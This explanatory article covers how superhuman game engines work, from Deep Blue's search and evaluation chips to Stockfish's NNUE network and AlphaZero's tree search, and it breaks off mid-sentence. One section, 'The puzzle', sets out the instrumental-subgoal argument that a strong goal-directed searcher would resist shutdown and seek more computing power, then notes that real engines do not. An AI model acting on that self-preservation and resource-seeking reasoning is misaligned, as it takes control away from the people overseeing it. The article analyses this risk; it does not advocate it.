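# Superhuman chess, Go and shogi engines from Deep Blue to MuZero, and what they show about goal-directed AI

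## What a game engine does and why its harmlessness needs explaining

A game engine is a program that takes a position in a board game and returns a move, usually with a score. The best-known engines play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and the top programs in all three are far stronger than the best human players. People use them to prepare for tournaments, check their own games and settle arguments about old ones. Hardly anyone thinks of them as dangerous. Explaining why they are harmless is harder than it looks, and the explanation depends on how the programs work.

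### Positions, plies and the game tree

Chess, shogi and Go share the same abstract form. Two players take turns, both can see the whole state of the game (game theorists call this *perfect information*), and nothing is left to chance. A position records where the pieces are, whose turn it is and any history the rules require. In chess, for example, it records whether the king has moved, since that rules out castling. The rules determine which moves are legal in each position, which position each move leads to, when the game ends and who has won. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number can record the result for both: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

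A *game tree* starts from any position and has a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each legal move from every resulting position, and so on until every line reaches a finished game. One move by one player is a *ply*. In chess, White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so the tree has 400 branches after two plies and continues to widen.

If a game's tree of possible moves is small enough, a program can play perfectly without any judgement by starting from the finished games and working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. This method solves tic-tac-toe instantly, but the trees for chess, Go and shogi are too large. Their size can be estimated by raising the typical number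 of legal moves per turn to the power of the number of turns in a typical game.

| Game | Legal moves per position | Plies per game | Possible lines of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 32 | 80 | about 10¹²⁰ |
| Shogi | about 92 | 115 | about 10²²⁶ |
| Go | about 250 | 150 | about 10³⁶⁰ |

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the chess figure in 1950. Shogi has a larger game tree than chess because a captured piece changes sides and can return on almost any empty square. A Go board has 361 points, and a player can legally play on nearly every empty one.

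On the best hardware, the chess engine Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions per second. A machine running at that speed since the Big Bang would have searched about 2 × 10²⁶ positions. Many lines of play lead to the same position, so chess has only around 10⁴⁴ distinct positions, but that is still about 10¹⁸ times as many as the machine would have searched. Stockfish's developers estimate in their FAQ that a search of every branch, at millions of positions per second, would get 8 plies deep, maybe 10. An engine therefore has to stop searching long before the end of the game and estimate which side is better placed to win.

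### The parts of an engine

Five parts do the work, and every engine has some version of each.

An engine needs a model of the rules so that it can work out what would follow from a move without playing it. In most engines, this model is hand-written code that returns the exact next position for any legal move. The search uses the model to build part of the game tree, and determines which branches to follow and how far. Where the search stops, an evaluation function scores the position without looking further ahead. The search then uses these scores to rate the moves available now. On Stockfish's current scale, a score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means a near-certain draw.

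The objective is the value of a finished game, which is the 1, ½ or 0 above. The evaluation is a forecast of the result and can be wrong. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers that go up when things go well. If an engine gives a high score to a lost position, its evaluation is bad but its objective is unchanged.

Finally, an engine has a channel for input and output. Stockfish is a command-line program that takes a line of text describing a position and returns a line of text with a move and a score. A separate program displays the board and pieces on the user's screen. If the input text describes an invalid position, Stockfish 19 (September 2026) prints an error message and exits.

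In older machines, some of these parts were visible in the hardware. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, describe the chip they designed for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The rules of chess are built into the wiring between 64 cells, one for each square of the board. The evaluation function fills two thirds of the chip, and the search controller takes up about a twentieth. To the rest of the computer, the chip appears as a block of memory addresses, and writing to one of them starts a search.

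Programmers have repeatedly replaced one part of an engine while keeping the others. Each replacement is something like an experiment, so it is reasonable to ask which part keeps an engine harmless.

### How strong the engines are

Chess measures strength with the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the standard formula, which for a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's comes to:

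E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

E is the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should therefore score about 91 points in 100 games, for example with 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A player who does better than the formula predicts gains rating points, and one who does worse loses them. In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points that ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* examined, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%, close to the predicted 91%.

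Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of them. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) calls the scale arbitrary in its regulations. Ratings are meaningful only within a group of players who have played each other, directly or through common opponents. The method also can't measure the gap between two players when one wins every game, because no finite gap predicts a perfect score. FIDE's table lists a notional difference of 800 points for that case.

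Both problems make it hard to compare engines with people. Magnus Carlsen heads the human list of December 2026 with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. Engines earn their ratings against other engines. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, has Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and at 3829 on another, for two variants of chess that shuffle the starting pieces. By the formula, Carlsen would score one point in about 1,700 games using the first rating, and one in about 370 using the second. Neither estimate is very reliable. Pohl (2026), who runs long test matches between Stockfish versions, has replaced the word Elo with "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that realistic human numbers for engines no longer exist. The Stockfish developers call a rating on the human scale almost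 impossible, because some human would first have to get a few wins and draws against the program.

Handicap games are more informative because humans do score in them. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, trained a network for games in which the program starts without one of its knights. Such a handicap normally decides a game between equals. Yet Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which the program beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman recounts two faster matches against Nakamura, the second with 3 minutes per side plus 2 seconds per move. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 with an extra knight and 9½ to 4½ with an extra rook.

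The time control matters in these results. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, played 14 games with an extra knight. He lost six and drew four of the ten games played at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move, then won one and drew three of the other four. The team concluded that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive. An extra knight may be enough for a grandmaster with time to think, but it is clearly too little in fast games, and the project has moved on to bigger handicaps. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win a 30-game series in which the engine gives up its queen and the opponent only a knight.

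Stockfish's developers rate version 18 above any human, even on old or cheap hardware, and in their tests version 19 was up to 44 rating points stronger. Programs had overtaken the best human shogi players by 2017 and the best Go players shortly before that.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
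| 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself |
| 2019 | DeepMind's MuZero matches that level in all three games with a network in place of hand-written rules in its search |
| 2020 | Stockfish adopts a small neural network as its main evaluation function, an idea from shogi programming |
| 2026 | Stockfish 19 appears, while the highest human rating stands at 2804 |

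AlphaGo came nineteen years after Deep Blue. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all appeared within four years, from 2016 to 2019, according to the bibliography in the *'AlphaGo' directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website.

### The puzzle

A *goal-directed* system chooses its actions by their expected contribution to some outcome. An engine's search is a very clear example, because it compares moves by what they lead to and picks the one that leads to the best result. Deep Blue also played some moves without comparing outcomes. Hsu and colleagues gave it an opening book, which they built from 300,000 past games by keeping the most frequent moves with good results. When Deep Blue played from the book, it looked up the move, and when the book ran out, the search took over. The definition leaves open whether an engine also *has* a goal in the way that a person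 does.

A *general agent* pursues goals across many kinds of situation, including ones its makers did not build it for. Game engines are far from general. Stockfish plays standard chess and a few versions of it with shuffled starting positions. Programmers have had to modify it to play other chess variants.

Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk start from goal-directed search and do not obviously require the system to be general. They run roughly as follows. A strong search for ways to reach an outcome will find whatever actions make that outcome more likely. Staying switched on, having more computing power and keeping others from interfering help with almost any outcome. These are usually called *instrumental subgoals*. A strong enough searcher will therefore pursue them whatever its final goal, and will come into conflict with people who want to switch it off or use its resources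 for something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the point with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

Real chess programs fit the first steps of this argument surprisingly well. Their search is superhuman, and more computing power helps them win. In experiments with the early chess machine Belle, which Hsu and colleagues cite, each doubling of search speed was worth close to 100 rating points at shallow depths. Being shut down in the middle of a game hurts a program's chances, since the clock keeps running. But the user sets the number of processor threads that Stockfish uses. The developers suggest leaving one or two threads free for other tasks, and Stockfish leaves them free. Its volunteers have run more than 10 billion test games, and there is no report of a program trying to acquire more hardware or to keep running when a user closed it.

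Chess engines' ratings are too high for weakness to explain their harmlessness. The engines are narrow, in that they only play chess, but this mostly restates the puzzle until we specify what the narrowness consists of. It could lie in the model of the rules, which contains only a board and pieces, so the search never reaches a state involving a power switch. It could also lie in the output channel, which allows only moves, or in the objective, which gives no value to anything after the game ends.

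These explanations differ on which changes would make an engine risky. If the narrow channel protects people, giving the engine access to more than a chessboard would be enough. If the model protects them, the engine would stay harmless even with that access, because its search would still consider only chess moves. The change to watch would then be the one MuZero made, which replaced the hand-written rules with a network that learns what follows from an action.

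## Alpha-beta search: Deep Blue and Stockfish

Deep Blue and Stockfish both use a basic design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. They search to a limited depth, score the positions they reach, and work back from those scores to choose a move. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chip, wrote that the chess programs of the late 1990s all still used this design.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Minimax is the rule for working back. Let scores be high when the engine stands well, and let V(p, d) be the value of position p when the engine looks d plies beyond it. Three lines define it:

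- V(p, 0) = eval(p), the score from the evaluation function.
- If the engine is to move in p, V(p, d) is the largest V(q, d − 1) among all positions q that one legal move can reach.
- If the opponent is to move in p, V(p, d) is the smallest V(q, d − 1) among those positions.

A finished game counts as its actual result, however many plies remain. The second and third lines define the value at each depth using values at the next smaller depth, so every value is ultimately calculated from finished games and the evaluation function. The engine plays the move with the highest value. Using the "smallest" value in the third line assumes that the opponent will find the reply that is worst for the engine.

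A small tree shows why much of this work is unnecessary. The engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions with scores of 3 and 5. The opponent would choose the 3, so A is worth 3. After B, the first reply leads to a position with a score of 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, which is less than A. The engine can therefore reject B without examining the second reply.

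Alpha-beta search applies this shortcut throughout the tree by carrying two numbers down each branch. Alpha is the score the engine can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. In the example, alpha is 3 when the search reaches B, and beta drops to 2 after the first reply. Once beta is no higher than alpha, the search can skip the rest of that branch because nothing there can change the choice. It still finds the same value for the starting position as full minimax.

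How much it saves depends on the order of the moves. If the engine had looked at B before A, it would have needed all four leaves (a leaf is a position where the search stops). Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives a formula for the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, a search that always tries the best move first has to visit

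W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. The first two terms come from two halves of a proof. To show that the engine can get at least a certain score, the search needs only one good move at each of the engine's turns, but it needs every reply at each of the opponent's. The number of branches therefore multiplies by W only at every second ply. Showing that the engine can get no more than that score takes the mirror image, and the two halves share one leaf.

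If each position has 35 legal moves, a minimax search 8 plies deep visits 35⁸ leaves, or about 2.25 trillion. With the best possible move ordering, alpha-beta visits only 3,001,249. Plain minimax visits about half as many at 4 plies, so good ordering roughly doubles the depth an engine can reach. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta visits as many leaves as minimax.

Ordering moves perfectly would require knowing the best move before the search, so programmers use rules of thumb. Most bad moves lose something to a capture, so engines try captures first, starting with those that win the most valuable pieces. A move that has just refuted one line often refutes similar lines too, so programs keep a list of such moves to try early.

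### The horizon effect and its remedies

A search that stops at a fixed depth can treat a delayed loss as an avoided one. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*. Marsland describes a position in which Black cannot save the queen but can put pawns, one at a time, in the path of a white bishop, which takes each one. Four pawn moves and four captures fill eight plies, so an 8-ply search ends with the queen still on the board and counts only the four pawns as lost. Black then gives up the pawns and loses the queen anyway.

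The search in this example correctly finds the line with the best score at the horizon, but that score is wrong. A search that compares many lines tends to pick lines whose scores are too high, so its choice depends heavily on where the evaluation is unreliable.

*Quiescence search* deals with the most common cause, stopping in the middle of an exchange of pieces. When the search reaches its normal depth, the side to move may either accept the current evaluation or make a capture. The opponent then has the same choice. This goes on until one side has no captures left or accepts the score. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching four more plies usually means examining up to a thousand times as many positions, while adding quiescence search means examining only two to four times as many.

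Quiescence search doesn't help much when the danger comes from quiet moves or long series of threats. *Singular extensions* partly address this. If one move in a position is much better than all the others, the engine searches deeper after it. Such a move is usually forced, for example because it is the only way to avoid checkmate, and human grandmasters calculate furthest in such positions. The test takes extra computation, because the engine has to search the alternatives to find out that they are worse.

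### One move by Deep Blue

The 1997 version of Deep Blue consisted of 30 IBM computers connected by a fast network. Each computer controlled 16 chess chips, for a total of 480, and each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The match rules required 40 moves in the first two hours, or about three minutes per move. Hsu's article and *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a longer account by the whole team, describe how the machine used this time.

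Deep Blue first looked for the position in its opening book, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three colleagues had written by hand for the match. The book held only about 4,000 positions, and Deep Blue had checked every one in overnight runs. If the position was not there, Deep Blue used an "extended book", a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. This usually influenced the search by giving a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and with success. Deep Blue then preferred a move with a bonus unless the search rated another move higher by more than that bonus. If one move's bonus was very large and the others' were much smaller, Deep Blue could play that move at once, without a search.

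The search ran in three layers. In a typical 12-ply search, one computer acted as master and searched the first four plies, which gave about a thousand positions, compared with more than a million under full minimax. All 30 computers then divided these positions among themselves and searched another four plies, for another thousandfold increase. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search.

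The programs on the 30 computers handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth. Hsu's team divided the work this way because the chips were fast, but their search was built into the circuit and nobody could change it beyond a few settings. The programs were ordinary C code, so the programmers could make their part of the search as selective as they liked without slowing the machine down.

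Deep Blue's designers made its search very selective. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead. The team concluded that no computer would ever be fast enough to match strong players by searching every line to the same depth. Deep Blue therefore gave credit for forced moves, in fractions of a ply. It gave more credit when a position had one good move than when it had three, and more for a threat of checkmate than for a smaller threat. The search kept a separate total for each player. When one player's total reached two plies, the search went deeper and subtracted the same amount of credit from the other player. A series of forcing moves could therefore extend the search, while a single check rarely did.

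This reduced Deep Blue's basic depth by about two plies. Over the 1997 match, a three-minute search covered every line to an average of 12.2 plies and followed forcing lines to about 40. Campbell and colleagues later used a smaller version of Deep Blue to search the position before the machine's 37th move in the second game. In a 12-ply search, the software layers went between 8 and 23 plies deep. The chips then extended the deepest lines to an estimated 29 to 39 plies.

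Hsu says Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second and nearly 40 billion per move. But Campbell and colleagues give an average of 126 million per second for the longer searches of the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. They found speeds near 200 million only in quiet positions. Both speeds are far below the roughly one billion positions per second that 480 chips could reach in theory. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among many processors because the result of one branch determines how much of the next is worth searching. The team estimated that the full machine used its chips with 8% efficiency in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones.

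When Deep Blue reached its time target, it normally played the best move found so far. If that move's score had just dropped by 15 points or more, it kept searching for a better one, for up to about a third of the time left on its clock. It reached that limit only once in the match.

### The hand-built evaluation

Deep Blue's evaluation function was essentially a sum of the values assigned to the patterns in a position. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns. To save time, it first calculated a rough score from the pieces and their squares, and worked out the rest only if the rough score was close enough to matter.

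One of the tables scored rooks. The chip classified each column of the board by whether an enemy pawn stood on it (2 cases), what blocked the rook's way (4), whether the rook's own side had a pawn there (2), how many rooks were in front of their own pawns (0, 1 or 2) and how close the column was to the centre (4). This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 cases, each with its own value. Each entry also included a bonus for columns next to the enemy king, and the chip reduced this bonus as pieces left the board. A rook behind a pawn that might soon capture something got about half the value it would get on an open column. According to Campbell and colleagues, this last detail was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

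People chose nearly all of these values by hand, but the team used automatic methods in two places. One program varied the weights of selected features and looked for those whose weights never settled, which suggested that the features needed better definitions. The other used machine learning to examine the weights for the pawns that shelter a king. It found that the hand-set weights were all too low, and the team raised them before the match.

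Hsu gives a practical reason for making all the weights adjustable: "Chess computers optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize." Sometimes this produced moves that no human would play. The team responded by adding patterns that no chess book mentions, because no human needs the warning, and by keeping the weights adjustable. They changed some of the weights between games in 1997.

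Nearly all the weights were used to forecast the result. One table instead raised or lowered the score of a draw to suit the opponent and the state of the match. This changed the goal of the search, and the people running the machine chose the adjustment.

The endgame databases gave exact results in place of the evaluation function's estimates. They covered every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns and kings, and some with six. Each position had a single bit recording whether the player to move was losing. When the search reached one of these positions, it used the stored result, and it used the evaluation function only to choose between positions with the same result.

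### The 1997 match

Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, winning the last two games after the first four left the score level. Hsu's explanation is that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses and it couldn't adapt. Hsu presents this as the project's central problem in his conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. An earlier machine had been good enough to win tournaments against grandmasters, but a match gives one opponent several games to learn.

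For the rematch, the team increased the number of chips from 216 to 480. They judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

Campbell and colleagues credit Deep Blue's success to several factors. They call the large search capacity, the uneven search and the complex evaluation critical, and give smaller roles to the extended book, the endgame databases and the tuning. None of the openings they had prepared specially for Kasparov came up, and only one game came close to needing the databases.

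Hsu reports that in early 1997 a hardware fault slowed a single Deep Blue chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a PC. The chip played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all. Since the speeds were about equal, its advantage must have come from its evaluation and search design. Hsu warns that the chip kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in those programs, so the result exaggerates its general strength. The 1997 match against Kasparov is also limited evidence of Deep Blue's strength. Its performance corresponds to a rating of about 2875, but the full 1997 machine only ever played the six games of that match.

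### How Stockfish searches

Stockfish needs no special chips. *Neural Networks for Chess* reports that Stockfish 8, from 2016, searched 70 million positions per second. That is about a third of the speed it gives for Deep Blue, but Stockfish 8 was a much stronger player. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) calls Stockfish the strongest open-source engine in the classical line, which combines alpha-beta with careful move ordering and a memory of positions already searched.

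Like Deep Blue, Stockfish uses *iterative deepening*. It searches to a depth of one ply, then starts again with two, then three, and continues until its time runs out. Repeating the shallower searches adds little work. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, which is about the best alpha-beta can do with 35 moves per position, all the earlier searches together take only a fifth as much work as the last one. The engine uses the results of each search to decide which moves to try first in the next, and it has a move ready whenever it has to stop.

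The memory is a *transposition table*. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, as when White advances the queen's pawn and the bishop's pawn beside it in either order. Stockfish stores each position with its score, the depth of the search that produced the score, and the best move found. When the position turns up again, the engine can reuse the score if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise it searches the stored move first. Deep Blue had such a table in its software but not in its chips.

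Once Stockfish has a good move, it also saves work by checking only whether each alternative is better, rather than calculating the alternative's exact score. If an alternative is better, Stockfish searches it again in full.

These methods leave the result of a fixed-depth search essentially unchanged. *Forward pruning* can change it, because it drops or shortens branches that only look unpromising. In one version, the *null move*, the engine tries passing its turn. If its position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the engine skips the full search of its real moves. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every legal move does harm and passing would be best. In another version, the engine searches moves late in its ordering less deeply and returns to them only if they do better than expected.

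Expert opinion on forward pruning has reversed. Marsland wrote in 1986 that it was generally unreliable and that programmers should avoid it. Deep Blue's designers left out null-move pruning because they saw too little evidence for it, then wrote in 2001 that pruning might have improved their search significantly. Stockfish relies on forward pruning to search far deeper than the formula for alpha-beta would allow. As a result, it can miss the best move even within the depth it reports. Its developers accept a shortcut if the program wins more test games with it than without it.

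With these methods, Stockfish was already far beyond human players while people still wrote its evaluation by hand. Version 11, from January 2020, was the last such version. The Stockfish developers estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time, or less than a fifth of a second for every three minutes. Version 11 was also 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. An engine therefore doesn't need any learned part to be superhuman at chess.

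### The network from shogi

The next change came from shogi, where the best programs before AlphaZero also combined alpha-beta with a hand-written evaluation. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes how the shogi programmer Yu Nasu asked in 2018 why alpha-beta shouldn't work with a neural network instead. Alpha-beta needs scores for millions of positions per second, and a large network is much too slow for that. Nasu's answer was that a network weaker than AlphaZero's would be enough if it judged positions better than the hand-written function and ran fast enough for the search.

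His design is the *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts about where a piece stands in relation to a king. One input might be 1 when Black's king is on g8 and a black queen is on d8, and 0 otherwise. There are 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 inputs for each king. At most 30 of them can be 1 at once, because a chess game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings.

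The first layer of the network adds up one list of numbers, or weights, for every input that is 1:

h = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ

Here b is a fixed starting list and k is the number of true inputs. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input switches off and another switches on. The engine updates the old h by subtracting the list for the knight on g1 and adding the list for the knight on f3. A capture needs one more subtraction. Only a king move requires the engine to repeat the whole sum, since every input for that king depends on its square. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) identifies this updating as the reason the network is fast enough for alpha-beta search. The remaining layers are small and turn h into a single score.

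Stockfish adopted the idea in version 12, in 2020. According to *Chess AI* (2021), its network had four layers and took about twice as long to evaluate a position as the old hand-written function. The developers had Stockfish search positions to a moderate depth with the old function, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores. One evaluation by the network therefore approximated the result of searching several plies ahead, which more than made up for the lost speed.

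The network first learned to score positions from the human-written evaluation, which the developers have since removed from the engine. For Stockfish 19, the training set contained hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, which learns from self-play. Alpha-beta search is still the core of Stockfish, but its evaluation of positions now comes largely from an engine of a different type.

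People still choose the network's inputs. In version 19, the Stockfish team removed some redundant inputs about threats and added inputs for pairs of pawns. They also dropped a second, smaller network that earlier versions had used in some positions, because it misjudged some of them. The finished engine stores the network's weights as small whole numbers, and the team now simulates this rounding during training so that it does less damage.

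### Stockfish 19 and its rivals

Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which means an expected score of about 56% against it. The developers also count game pairs, in which the two versions play the same opening twice and swap colours. Version 19 won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. Version 18 had gained up to 46 points over version 17, so progress has hardly slowed. Each version was tested against the one before, and the gain against other engines may be different.

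Stockfish has become much stronger since its first version. *PAWN* (2026) gives ratings of 2747 for that version and 3692 for Stockfish 18. By the Elo formula, the first version would score less than half a point on average in 100 games against Stockfish 18.

The main public contest is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports the final of Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. A development version of Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row. By the same formula, the score corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points.

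Stockfish is probably still the strongest engine, but other lists show a closer race. On Banks's September list, Reckless is 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18 in one kind of shuffled chess and 7 points behind in the other, both within the margin of error. Stockfish 19 was just entering the tests. After Season 28, Chessdom wrote that at least six engines could now compete for a place in the final, up from the three that used to dominate.

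### What a reader can inspect

Anyone can download Stockfish's source code, its network-training program and the records of its test games. Readers can learn more from some of these than from others.

| Part | Deep Blue in 1997 | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess | Wiring on the chip | Readable code |
| Search | C code for the upper plies, fixed circuits for the last ones | Readable code |
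| Evaluation | About 8,000 patterns with chess meanings and adjustable values | Network weights, most with no chess meaning of their own |
| Source of the evaluation | Grandmasters' advice and tuning by hand | Public training code and scores from a Leela network |

A programmer can read Stockfish's rules and search code and say what each line is for. The code that runs the network is just as readable, since it consists of additions and multiplications, but the weights are much harder to interpret. Someone who wanted to know why Deep Blue scored a position well could list the patterns and their values. For Stockfish 19, the corresponding list would be a long series of numbers that mean little on their own.

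The developers therefore judge a network by its results, which they can do without understanding what its weights represent. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) lists a typical change, in which a developer replaced the network with one trained by a faster method. The new network was a little slower in play, but its better evaluation outweighed this in games with very long time limits. NextChessMove also tests each new build in 20,000 games against Stockfish 14.

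An engine built from readable parts can also be hard to predict. Deep Blue's designers understood all of its patterns but still had to correct moves that surprised them. Small timing differences between processors could also change how it searched the same position, which made faults hard to trace. In both engines, readable code generates billions of positions that nobody will look at. A user can at least have Stockfish show the line of play behind its choice and check that line on a board.

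In 2020 Stockfish replaced an evaluation that people could read with a neural network that they mostly can't. It remained as harmless as before, so its safety can't have depended on people understanding the evaluation. The search takes only one number from the network for each position. If that number is wrong, Stockfish may choose a bad move, but it still chooses from the list of moves that the hand-coded rules produced.

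## Tree search guided by a self-taught network: AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Stockfish's programmers replaced its evaluation function but kept alpha-beta search. DeepMind replaced both in its Go programs because neither had worked in Go.

### Why alpha-beta did poorly at Go

A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would have to visit about 7.8 billion leaves to look 8 plies ahead, compared with 3 million in chess. Eight plies is also a smaller share of a Go game, which lasts nearly twice as long as a chess game.

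Evaluating positions was probably the bigger obstacle. A chess programmer can start by counting pieces, which alone gives the right evaluation fairly often. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on which groups of stones will survive. That can stay unsettled for a hundred moves. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist found heuristics that worked for Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, note that alpha-beta had produced superhuman programs for chess, checkers and Othello but had not been effective in Go.

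Go programmers replaced the evaluation function with *rollouts*. To evaluate a position, the program plays the game out from there to the end with quick, partly random moves and records who wins, since the rules alone are enough to score a finished game. A single rollout is almost useless as a forecast, but the average of thousands is usable. Rollouts had already produced superhuman programs for backgammon and Scrabble, but in Go they reached only a weak amateur level.

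*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), introduced in 2006, added a tree to the rollouts. The program visits moves that have done well so far more often, so the tree grows unevenly. MCTS programs that also used move patterns from human games reached strong amateur level and stayed there until AlphaGo.

AlphaGo and its successors kept tree search but used neural networks to evaluate moves and positions. The networks produce a *policy*, a probability for each legal move, which lets the search ignore most of the 250 branches. They also produce a *value*, a forecast of the result, which lets the search stop long before the game ends.

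### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero uses the simplest version of this search. It counts a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so its values range from −1 to +1. For every move in the tree, the program stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits n, the sum W of the values they returned, and their average Q = W/n. Each *simulation* updates these numbers in four steps.

*Select.* The simulation starts at the current position and follows one move after another down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score:

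score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The other term is a bonus, which is large for moves that the policy gives a high probability and that the search has rarely tried.

The *expand* step begins when the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program uses the hand-coded rules to list the legal moves there, then adds them with n, W and Q set to zero. The policy sets P for each move.

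To *evaluate* the new position, the program uses the value v from the same pass through the network. If the game is over in that position, it uses the actual result instead, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains.

In the backup step, the program goes back along the path it took. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to n, adds v to W and recalculates Q. The sign of v changes at every step because a result that is good for one player is bad for the other.

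For example, suppose c = 1 and a position has had 9 visits, 8 to move A and 1 to move B.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.2 × 3 / 9 = 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 × 3 / 2 = 0.90 | 1.20 |

A has the better average, but the search tries B next because the policy gives B a higher probability and one visit is little evidence against it. Suppose this simulation returns a value of 0.10. B now has two visits, its average falls to (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20, and N rises to 10. B's new score is 0.20 + 0.6 × 3.16/3 = 0.83, while A's is still 0.57, so the search tries B again. If the next two visits also return 0.10, B's score drops to 0.57 and A's rises to 0.58 because its bonus has grown slightly, so the search goes back to A.

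Because of the square root, a move's bonus grows as the search visits other moves, so the search would eventually try every move with a probability above zero. This can take a long time, though. With 800 visits to the position and a probability of 0.001, the bonus of an untried move is only about 0.03.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This guards against choosing a rarely tried move that has a high average by luck. In one game against Stockfish, the AlphaZero team recorded the tree at intervals between 100 and a million simulations. The search explored advancing the c-pawn on move 30 but settled on the d-pawn.

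MCTS also handles evaluation errors differently from alpha-beta. In a minimax search, one badly overrated leaf can decide the move, as in the horizon effect. MCTS averages over all the leaves below a move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that this cancelling is why MCTS works so well with a neural network, which evaluates positions better than a hand-written function but makes occasional odd mistakes. However, if the opponent has one strong reply among thirty weak ones, the average makes the move look too good until the search has found that reply and given it most of the visits.

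### The training loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns only from games the program plays against itself. The program plays these games and trains the network on them at the same time.

In one half, the program plays both sides, running 800 simulations for each move with the latest version of the network. It then picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, so a move with 60% of the visits has a 60% chance. It also mixes random noise into the policy's probabilities at the current position, so that it sometimes tries moves with low probabilities. Without this variety, self-play could settle into a narrow set of games and never expose their flaws.

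After each game, the program stores every position with the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result from the point of view of the player to move (z).

In the other half, the network trains on random batches of 4,096 of these positions. Training adjusts the weights θ in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs v and p were:

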